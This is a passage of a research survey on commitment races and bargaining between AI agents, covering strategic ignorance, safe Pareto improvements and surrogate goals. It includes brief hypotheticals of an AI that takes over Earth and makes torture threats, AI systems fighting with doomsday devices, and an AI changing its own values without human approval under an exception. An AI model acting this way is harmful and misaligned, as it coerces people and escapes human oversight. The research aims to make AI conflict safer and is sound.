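There is some reason to expect agreement. DiGiovanni points out that evolution tends to favour a preference for equal treatment, and that fair demands are safer because more agents will accept them. But these points don't determine what is fair when the two sides are in different positions, as with the grain companies that disagreed about the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

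Agents that accept the same decision theory may still bargain differently, because they notice different evidence or describe the problem in different ways. The best bargaining method also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories may learn different methods. Well-informed people still disagree about basic puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, and DiGiovanni takes this as evidence that highly capable agents might disagree too.

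Agents could also come to agree only after they have committed themselves. An AI system might become powerful enough for high-stakes bargaining long before its reasoning about bargaining is at its best. If it commits itself before then, it may later understand why another agent's idea of fairness was reasonable and still be unable to accept it.

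## Can an agent gain by not working something out?

An agent that commits itself before it understands bargaining may regret it, but one that first works out what its opponents will do may end up giving in to them. An agent could avoid both problems if it could keep learning about everything except its opponents. This would be a form of deliberate ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something one could learn.

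*Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) gives an everyday example. When two people are about to bump into each other on a crowded street and only one has noticed, that person steps aside and the other walks straight on. Someone who expects a collision can therefore look at the ground and leave it to others to make way. Pretending not to have noticed is enough on the street, but it would not fool an agent that can follow one's reasoning, so against such an agent the ignorance has to be real.

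### What a blindfold does in Chicken

A driver in Chicken who can see the other driver's move gets 1, because he goes straight and she swerves. She could put on a blindfold before he chooses. With the payoffs used so far, the effect depends on what he can see:

- If he sees the blindfold but can't see or predict her move, neither driver knows what the other will do, and in the randomised equilibrium each averages 2.
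- If he sees the blindfold and can also see or predict her move, she becomes the leader. She goes straight, he swerves, and she gets 4.
- If he doesn't notice the blindfold, he goes straight because he expects her to see him and swerve. She gets 1 if she swerves anyway and 0 if she goes straight.

So the blindfold helps her only if he knows about it, and it helps her most if he can see what she does. As Kokotajlo pointed out, it works as a commitment because it blocks information from him to her but not from her to him, and a commitment influences people through what they learn about it.

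Both drivers can also use this strategy at once. Suppose she is blindfolded and thinks that, with probability *q*, he is too and will go straight whatever she does. Otherwise he is watching and will respond to her move. Going straight gives her 4(1 − *q*) on average and swerving always gives her 1, so she should go straight unless *q* is above 3/4. If he is also blindfolded and reasons the same way, they both go straight and crash.

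According to Yudkowsky, an agent that can ignore what it learns has no need to avoid learning it. But the two strategies differ in what the agent has to prove. A driver watching the road has to convince the other driver that she won't react to what she sees, whereas a blindfolded driver only has to show him the blindfold. It is harder to prove that an agent hasn't done a calculation. A program can let its opponent read its code and confirm that it never simulates him, but if the supplier's negotiator says she spent her free hour reading a novel, the buyer has only her word for it.

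### Declining to simulate the other side

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* applies the idea to superintelligent systems that can simulate each other. The post begins with a story set in 2050, in which people use a friendly AI system to simulate other ways history could have gone. In half of the simulations, an AI system that cares only about paperclips takes over the Earth. That system knows some civilisations will simulate it, and it threatens to simulate them in return and torture them unless they make paperclips. The people check its code, see that it would carry out the threat, and give in.

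According to the post, they made a mistake by running the simulations before committing themselves. They should first have committed never to give in to threats, and to do half as much harm to any aggressor as it did to them. The other system would then have lost paperclips by carrying out its threat, so it would have had no reason to threaten them.

The post concluded from this that agents in a commitment race have plenty of time to think. An agent only has to commit itself before it simulates the others, and before its reasoning becomes so long that they can't simulate it to find out what it has committed itself to.

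A few days later, the writer found the flaw described in the previous section: others may make an exception for immovable agents that committed themselves in ignorance, and give in to them. This undermines the advice not to simulate, because agents that follow it commit themselves in ignorance, so others could safely make the exception for them. Large demands could then win after all, since an agent that happened to demand 80% of a pie would get 80% from anyone who made the exception, while one that demanded 49% would get less. The writer stopped claiming that agents can easily resist each other's influence by not simulating each other, and kept only the claim about the penalties in the pie example.

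### Postponing thought about adversaries

Kokotajlo has proposed a more selective kind of ignorance for agents that reason with a logical inductor. The agent would keep running the inductor but at first avoid thinking much about what hostile or exploitative agents might do. It would study commitment races and cooperation in general until it had found and adopted a bargaining strategy with good properties. It would think in detail about its adversaries' likely commitments only after that.

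In policy selection, the agent chooses its policy early, when it knows little about anything. Kokotajlo's agent would choose its policy after learning a lot about bargaining but before learning much about its opponents. This is possible because logical time isn't a single scale. An agent can work out many theorems about bargaining without working out what its opponent will choose.

In the invented example with three stages, the agent did best by stopping at stage 2, where it averaged $700,300. If it could continue to stage 3 without working out the forecast, and would then choose a sensible policy 90% of the time, it would average $900,100.

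### Finding out by accident

To avoid a subject, an agent must already know enough about it to recognise it. The negotiator might read the buyer's old letters to check delivery dates and notice that he has never improved an offer after a refusal. She can't know which letters are safe until she has read them. If she reads none of them, she also misses anything helpful in them.

The April 2025 post raised this worry even before its writer found the flaw. The plan requires both sides to think clearly about what to commit to without accidentally imagining each other in enough detail to be influenced by each other's threats. At that point, the writer still gave the plan a 75% chance of working.

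In the three-stage example, let *r* be the probability that the agent works out the forecast by accident on its way to stage 3 and so gets only $1,000. Continuing to stage 3 is better than stopping at stage 2 if *r* is below about 22%. But the agent would have to estimate *r* without looking closely at the thoughts it is trying to avoid.

An agent can also predict its opponent through general reasoning. If it works out how any rational agent should act in a commitment race, it has also worked out what a rational opponent will do. In the extreme case of two identical programs, each predicts the other by making its own plans. Such predictions are even harder to avoid with a logical inductor, because it forecasts from patterns in similar cases and its traders aren't divided into separate subjects that the agent could switch off.

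The pie example depends on some prediction because, according to the post, superintelligent agents would match their demands closely by understanding each other's biases. Each agent would therefore need to know the other well enough to guess its demand, but not so well that the guess gives it a reason to yield.

An agent could commit in advance to ignore anything it works out by accident. This is updatelessness again, with the same problem of choosing what to ignore. If the agent could be sure of keeping this commitment, it would have little need to avoid the reasoning. Postponing the reasoning is most useful to an agent that doubts it would keep the commitment or can't convince others that it would.

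Kokotajlo's proposal also requires agents to adopt this restraint before they accidentally learn too much about each other. While one agent studies bargaining in general, others may be studying that agent.

### Cooperating without looking at the cost

Ignorance can also help an agent by making others trust it. People are impressed by a colleague who immediately agrees to proofread a paper, and wary of one who first asks how many pages it has. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with a model in which a player can avoid learning her own costs. In their envelope game, each round has four steps:

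1. Player 1 receives a sealed envelope that contains the size of her temptation to defect. The temptation is low with probability *p*, which is above 1/2, and high otherwise.
2. She decides whether to look inside.
3. She cooperates or defects. If she cooperates, she gets *a* and player 2 gets *b*. If she defects, she gets *c*ₗ when the temptation is low or *c*ₕ when it is high, and player 2 gets *d*, which is negative.
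4. Player 2 has seen whether she looked and what she did. He ends the relationship or continues it, in which case there is another round with probability *w*.

Defecting always gives her a higher payoff in the current round, so *c*ₕ > *c*ₗ > *a* > 0. It also hurts player 2 so much that *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* is below zero, so he would rather have no relationship than one with a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

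Suppose player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 looks. It is then an equilibrium for her to cooperate without looking if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ

The left side is her expected payoff from lasting cooperation, and the right side is her average payoff from defecting once. She compares cooperation with the average temptation because looking would end the relationship anyway. If player 2 instead leaves only when she defects, she can look every time, and cooperation has to be worth at least as much as the highest temptation. The condition is then *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ, which is harder to meet.

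For example, let *a* = 1, *c*ₗ = 2, *c*ₕ = 10, *b* = 1, *d* = −5, *p* = 3/4 and *w* = 0.8. Player 1's average total payoffs are:

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 leaves if she looks | Player 2 leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate without looking** | 5 | 5 |
| **Look and always cooperate** | 1 | 5 |
| **Look and cooperate only if the temptation is low** | 3.25 | 8.13 |
| **Always defect** | 4 | 4 |

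In the first column, she does best by leaving the envelope closed. In the second, she does best by looking and then defecting if the temptation is high, and player 2 then loses 1.25 on average. With these payoffs, cooperation without looking is an equilibrium if *w* is at least 0.75, whereas cooperation with looking requires *w* to be at least 0.9.

Whether player 1 looked doesn't affect player 2's payoff except through her actions, but he does better to pay attention to it if there is even a small chance that she will look. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that started with random mixtures of strategies and in which more successful strategies spread. Cooperation without looking often emerged where the model allows it, and so did constant defection, which is always an equilibrium if player 2 always leaves.

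A driver who wears a blindfold in Chicken gains but leaves the other driver worse off, whereas here both players gain. Both strategies work only if the other player can see them. In people, hesitation, wider pupils and a faster heartbeat often reveal deliberation.

In another version of the model, player 1 can look to learn how likely the relationship is to continue. She can earn trust by not checking whether her partner will ever be able to repay her. This bears on games between agents that simulate each other, in which cooperation unravels if an agent knows it is in the last round. An agent that visibly refuses to find out which round it is in could keep the cooperation going. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) offers a related model for players who meet only once.

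### Do people avoid harmful information?

*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) tested deliberate ignorance with 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 15 rounds, two players, A and B, divided 100 points. Each demanded a number of points, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. B went second and could usually decide whether to see A's demand before choosing. The players kept their roles but changed partners at random.

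If B sees the demand, A can ask for 99 or 100 points, and a purely selfish B can do no better than take what is left. If B has refused to look and A knows it, both have to choose blindly, and an equal split is the obvious solution. B should therefore refuse to look if A will know of the refusal, and look otherwise.

When A knew B's decision, fewer than 40% of B players refused to look at the beginning, but more than 85% did so by the end. When B had to decide before A's demand but A didn't learn the decision, only 18% refused on average. The averages over all rounds were:

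| | A's demand | B's earnings | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A knows that B didn't look** | 49.6 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| **A knows that B looked** | 63.3 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| **A doesn't know, and B didn't look** | 59.9 | 21.4 | 45.2 |
| **A doesn't know, and B looked** | 59.9 | 33.7 | 80.3 |

B players who refused to look earned more than those who looked when A knew about the refusal, and less when A didn't. Because the B players chose whether to look, those who refused may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the theory predicts this reversal. The reversal also fits the analysis of the two firms, in which the harm came from the first firm's belief about what its rival could see.

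A players earned about 46 points whether or not they knew that B had looked, so B's visible ignorance didn't reduce A's earnings. The gain came from fewer failed deals. B players who saw a large demand often asked for too much themselves, which left both players with nothing. In a version where B always saw the demand, 70% of B players did this when A asked for 80 points.

This success depended on a shared idea of fairness. When neither player sees the other's demand, any two demands that add up to 100 points are an equilibrium. Players in role A who knew that B hadn't looked asked for exactly 50 in 343 of 382 cases.

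People also needed practice to see the benefit of ignorance, and in some games they hardly learned it. Poulsen and Roos contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which participants acted as competing firms. Many waited to see the other firm's output even though this put them at a disadvantage, and the proportion who waited fell only slowly.

Even the opportunity to look can harm an agent. Conrads and Irlenbusch describe a 2007 experiment by Poulsen and Tan in which responders set the smallest offer they would accept. Responders set a higher minimum when proposers could look it up for free than when proposers couldn't. A third of the proposers chose not to look and offered an equal split.

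### Ignorance as an excuse

Conrads and Irlenbusch studied a different kind of ignorance with 592 participants at the University of Cologne. A proposer offered one of two divisions, and the responder could accept it or reject it and leave both with nothing. Option A always paid the proposer more than option B. A random draw decided whether option A was also better for the responder or worse. The responder always knew the result of the draw, and the experiment varied what the proposer knew:

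- When the proposer knew the result, responders often rejected option A if it was bad for them.
- When the proposer couldn't know the result, responders accepted almost every offer, including bad ones.
- When the proposer could choose whether to find out, and the responder learned of this choice, responders tended to reject bad offers less often if the proposer had stayed ignorant.
- When a proposer's attempt to find out failed half the time, responders accepted significantly more bad offers from ignorant proposers than from informed ones.

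In the last version, the responder couldn't tell whether the proposer had wanted to know. If half of all proposers try to find out, a third of those who remain ignorant have tried and failed, so the other two thirds, who never tried, have an excuse. But responders didn't punish proposers who were openly ignorant on purpose, though Conrads and Irlenbusch had expected them to.

These proposers benefited from people's tendency to judge harm less severely if the person who caused it didn't know about it, not from avoiding a prediction of the responder's strategy. A responder who cared only about money would accept every offer anyway, so this kind of ignorance would gain a proposer nothing against her.

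Earlier bargaining experiments had mixed results on whether ignorance helps. In a 1960 study by Siegel and Fouraker, a seller who didn't know the buyer's payoffs tended to do better than the fully informed buyer, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. But Roth and Murnighan found in 1982 that negotiators exploited opponents who didn't know how much money there was to divide by making them lower offers.

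There is more direct evidence that people trust those who don't calculate. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read about people who had returned a lost wallet, and judged those who did so without hesitation more favourably than those who hesitated. In 2016, Jillian Jordan and her co-authors tested the idea with real choices in two experiments. In one, participants decided whether to find out how much it would cost them to help someone. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants thought about the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating if others could observe how they decided. Observers placed more trust in those who helped without calculating, and these people did turn out to be more trustworthy.

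### Language models in cooperation games

Researchers have also compared language models that reason at length before answering with models that answer directly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent work in which models with stronger reasoning abilities cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in games where players contribute to a shared fund. In the paper's own experiments, recent models consistently defected in single-round versions of such games, with or without extended reasoning. These comparisons show how deliberation affects a model's choice, but not what happens to an agent because others predict that it will deliberate. Testing that would require opponents who know how long the model reasons and can change their own choices in response, as the A players did in Copenhagen.

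*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) is a research note on prediction between agents that influence each other without communicating or otherwise interacting causally. A commenter thought Chan had shown that some models have superrational tendencies, meaning they cooperate because they expect others who reason as they do to cooperate too. This seems to stop some recent models from defecting against identical copies of themselves. But the commenter warned that a model that merely assumes others think alike can be exploited by models that don't, and saw some evidence that GPT-5, the note's main example, is vulnerable to this. An agent can cooperate with its own copy without simulating it, but if it refuses to predict what a different agent will do, it may fail to notice that the other is going to defect.

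## Which rules and agreements would let agents think longer first?

An agent that avoids thinking about its opponents may miss a threat or a good offer. It could instead commit early, but only to something that still lets it think more later.

### Committing only to a procedure

The effect of a conditional commitment depends on facts the agent will learn later. Jesse Clifton, who studies bargaining between AI systems, proposed one in reply to Kokotajlo. An agent would commit only to a procedure for bargaining. When it met a bargaining partner, the two would agree on a model of their situation, using whatever they knew by then, and then apply a bargaining rule to it.

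Suppose the two grain companies adopt the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule before they know whether the second company can process five loads or ten. If it can process five, the first company gets 6.67 loads, and if it can process ten, each gets five. A company that had committed to demanding 6.67 loads would have to demand that amount in both cases.

The companies still have to choose the same rule in advance, or they will clash as before. They also need compatible procedures for agreeing on the facts. Clifton acknowledged both gaps and hoped that an agent could word its commitment flexibly enough to accept reasonable procedures it hadn't thought of.

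Kokotajlo found the idea reasonable but asked what would happen with an otherwise cooperative agent that didn't want to agree on a model. Kokotajlo also wanted a stronger reason to think this commitment was safe, because several others that once seemed good had turned out to be dangerous. Clifton then suggested a "deliberation module", a part of the agent that could release it from the procedure if a partner gave convincing reasons. Kokotajlo liked this, provided the module reasoned from general principles, because a module that looked only at consequences would give in to threats.

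Choosing the conditions is hard because, as Kokotajlo points out about exceptions, finding the right ones takes much of the thought that the agent wanted to postpone. Others can also exploit an agent that gives way too readily. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives this as a reason why two AI systems might each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource, even if they could promise to drop it when their demands conflict.

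### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol gives agents time to discover a clash after they have committed themselves. It is as if a steering wheel thrown out of the window flew back a minute later and the driver could decide whether to catch it. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as the Ethereum network, which can carry out contracts automatically, or a powerful international body. The system records the time of each commitment and enforces three rules:

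1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, which nobody can shorten.
2. Until then, the agent may withdraw it. Before the deadline, the agent submits its final decision in a scrambled form that others can't read but can check later, and it reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. An agent's decision may depend on another agent's decision only if the other's deadline comes first.

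In the protocol's main example, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one goes straight, that driver gains 10 and the other loses 20. The delay is one minute. Alice commits to going straight, and a second later Bob does the same, because he hasn't yet seen her commitment. Normally they would crash, but under the protocol they find out who committed first while they can still withdraw. Alice decides not to withdraw, and Bob decides to withdraw unless she does. When they reveal their decisions, her commitment stands and his lapses, so he swerves.

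The secrecy is meant to prevent a new race at the deadline. If agents could finalize a commitment early, each would hurry to do so. For example, if Bob could prove during the delay that he would never withdraw, Alice might withdraw first. With these rules, speed matters only at the beginning. Submitting a decision quickly might still hint that an agent doesn't intend to withdraw, so the designer also considered a minimum wait before submission.

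A fourth rule lets the drivers improve on what they chose hastily. An agent with a later deadline may let an earlier agent's decision depend on the later agent's decision. Bob could offer that, if Alice stops, he will stop too, declare publicly that she is the braver driver, and pay her 1. She would gain 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. She can withdraw on condition that he keeps his side of the deal. But she might reject his offer in the hope of a better one, so the protocol would also need a time limit on offers.

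The protocol helps agents whose messages cross, like Schelling's buyer and seller, who bargain by letter. It also helps agents that need time to work out whether complicated commitments are compatible. But it depends on a shared record of who was first, which agents that only predict each other don't have. It also can't hide a decision that others can foresee. If Alice knows that Bob will insist even when he comes second, she has a reason to withdraw, so Bob gains by being that sort of driver.

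To enforce the protocol, the system has to make it hard for agents to bind themselves elsewhere. One commenter expected whoever commits first to choose an irrevocable commitment outside the system. The reply was that Alice keeps her advantage anyway, because her commitment becomes final before Bob's. But an agent that expects to be slower than the others still has a reason to seek another way to bind itself. The designer hoped that agents would use the system because everyone else did, and would penalise commitments made outside it, although each agent would prefer to leave the penalising to others. An agent could also exploit a loophole by announcing its decision and having a trusted go-between submit it, which would make the announcement credible before the deadline.

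### Giving others a reason to play fair

A commenter on Soto's essay proposed designing an agent's decision rule so that others do best by playing their part in a joint policy the agent considers fair. Others would then gain by studying the agent, and the agent could safely study them.

With the payoffs from the start of the report, suppose Alice thinks it fair that both drivers swerve and get 3 each. If she learns that Bob will always go straight, she swerves slightly less than three times in four, so he averages slightly less than 3. This is Yudkowsky's answer to unfair demands, applied to Chicken, and Alice averages about 0.25 less than if she always swerved. The commenter would also let Bob's payoff rise as his policy came closer to Alice's idea of fairness, giving him a reason to move towards it.

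Soto's reply to Yudkowsky also applies here, since Bob may have a different idea of fairness and set up his own penalties. The commenter hoped that agents could agree at a higher level on how to resolve conflicts of interest, perhaps with a method from social choice theory, which studies ways of combining people's preferences. But they would have to agree on this before committing themselves. Soto also argued that an agent must be completely updateless if no information is to harm it, which would tie it to its early beliefs.

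### Making a clash less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents play that leaves each of them at least as well off as their original way of playing would have, however that would have turned out. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair or on what would have happened without the change. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for games that people have representatives play for them.

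Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, with these payoffs:

| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **First goes straight** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and himself 0 whatever she does. He would never do this on his own, because swerving is always better for him.

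The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 3 to each. But a driver who is sure the other will swerve expects 5 and will refuse, and even a driver who isn't sure has a reason to pretend to be.

Instead, they can play a token game, in which each announces "swerve" or "straight" and both have committed in advance to what will follow. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied such games as a way to use promises that others can check afterwards. Here, if both announce "straight", a random draw makes them crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise has both swerve, for an average of −2 each. After any other pair of announcements, the second driver concedes and the first pays him 3, 4 or 5 out of her 8. The payoffs are then:

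| | Second announces "swerve" | Second announces "straight" |
|---|---|---|
| **First announces "swerve"** | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **First announces "straight"** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |

Each number is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the drivers' incentives are the same. In both games, "straight" is the better choice if the other driver chooses it less than one time in six. Two stubborn drivers will therefore still clash, but each now loses 2 instead of 9. No outcome is worse for either driver than it was in the original game.

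Making only the crash less severe would not be safe. If the drivers changed the crash payoff from −9 to −2 and left the other payoffs alone, going straight would be the better choice as long as the other driver went straight less than two times in five. In the randomised equilibrium, each driver would then average 2.2, compared with 2.67 in the original game and 3.83 in the token game.

Many games have no safe Pareto improvement if the players can only choose among the original moves. In experiments with randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made such improvements much more common.

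### When would each side accept one?

The drivers sign a joint agreement, but agents in a race may have to choose their strategies separately. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, let each agent add a renegotiation step to the program it would have used anyway:

1. The program checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If not, it plays as it originally would have.
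2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If the result is wasteful, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept, all at least as good for both.
4. If the sets overlap, the programs play an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise they play as originally planned.

For example, two AI systems might negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they then fight for control without the device.

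Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explain in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* why each side might choose this on its own. Two countries are dividing a territory worth 100, and if they fail to agree, they fight a war in which each loses 50. Suppose each offers to replace the war with a milder fallback that leaves both at 0, the same as giving up the whole territory. The offer changes nothing if they reach a deal, and it leaves each 50 better off if they don't. Neither can gain by deliberately letting the talks fail, because it would do at least as well by accepting whatever the other demands.

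The fallback reduces the harm a country risks by demanding too much, so the argument works only if both bargain as they would have without it. The guarantee is also modest, since each country is sure of only 0 or more, while any peaceful division would give them a total of 100. A fallback that gave either country more would revive the original dispute, because each might hold out for the version that favours it.

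Macé and colleagues list several conditions for their result:

- The agents commit independently, and neither treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.
- Each can verify the other's commitment, for example by reading its code.
- Each knows the other's options and what every outcome is worth to both.
- Neither expects the other to bargain harder because it has offered a milder fallback.

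The independence condition excludes much of what drives a commitment race, because agents in a race try to influence each other by committing first. According to DiGiovanni, unpublished work suggests that the core of the argument doesn't need this condition, but nobody has checked it precisely.

An agent that expects a fallback may bargain harder, just as people with insurance may take more risks. To avoid this, an agent could demand the same share whether or not the other side accepts the fallback, which DiGiovanni calls participation independence. A stricter requirement, foreknowledge independence, is that the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't accept. An agent that demands 60% from everybody, but would have demanded 50% with that knowledge, meets only the weaker requirement. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter one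 is necessary. To check either, an agent has to know how the other would have behaved in a different case, which is another logical counterfactual. Another flaw in the 2024 method is that it offers the fallback even to opponents that renegotiate aggressively, so they have little to lose.

A surrogate goal might avoid some of these difficulties. An agent's creators make it care about something they don't mind losing, so that others can threaten that instead of what the creators value. If the agent gives in equally often to both kinds of threat, the threatener loses nothing by threatening the surrogate, and carrying out that threat doesn't harm the creators. The threatener must believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate. But as *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out, a surrogate goal doesn't make the threatener worse off, whereas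 a commitment never to give in does.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies worst-case risks from AI, published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026. The Center plans to test whether current AI models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, study how agents might lose the incentive or the ability to adopt such improvements, and prepare to hand some of this research to AI assistants. For now, it wants AI companies to keep safe Pareto improvements possible where this is easy, and isn't asking for expensive changes to training.

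### What can wait for wiser successors?

DiGiovanni has suggested leaving the choice of bargaining strategy mostly to more capable AI systems, while putting safeguards such as safe Pareto improvements in place early. This is good advice for deciding how large a share to demand, or which rule of division to follow, because a later agent will know more about its partners and about bargaining. Waiting is still risky, since other agents may commit themselves in the meantime, but safeguards that make a clash less destructive would limit the harm.

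Some safeguards may not work if agents adopt them late. According to DiGiovanni, an agent arguably has to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment. An agent that already cares about the surrogate has something to lose in a conflict, so it has no reason to inflate its demands. If it sets its demands first, knowing that threats will later target something it doesn't yet care about, it can demand more at little risk to itself.

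Developers could also accidentally prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal as a safeguard. Suppose they forbid the system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could approve. The system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot ask a human, and expects this to add very little risk. The low risk depends on the system applying the exception honestly.

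In June 2025, DiGiovanni gave a more general reason why people can't leave everything to their successors. No experiment can show which decision theory is correct or what beliefs an agent should start with, so successors' answers may depend on the attitudes they inherit. In DiGiovanni's invented dialogue, two copies of a very capable AI system try to decide how to deal with distant agents. They keep asking more copies to think about it, then look up what their developers believed, but they don't know how to improve on those beliefs either.

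Even a commitment to act wisely can bind an agent to reasoning it later rejects. An AI system might commit to whatever the wisest version of its original self would have wanted, but define that version by its present way of assigning prior probabilities. It would then remain bound by that method even after rejecting it. An agent might also commit before it has thought of a better option. For example, Alice might commit to accepting any offer above 20% because she is afraid of a fight, before she has thought of accepting low offers only some of the time, which she would have preferred. Open-minded updatelessness is meant to allow for such discoveries, but it isn't clear how to specify it well enough.

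DiGiovanni also doubts that early AI systems will necessarily handle commitment races better than people who specialise in them, because skill at other problems may not carry over. At a minimum, developers could tell these systems to be cautious about commitment races and to consult humans before making irreversible commitments. The humans would have to understand the problems well enough to give useful advice, and the system would need enough time to ask.
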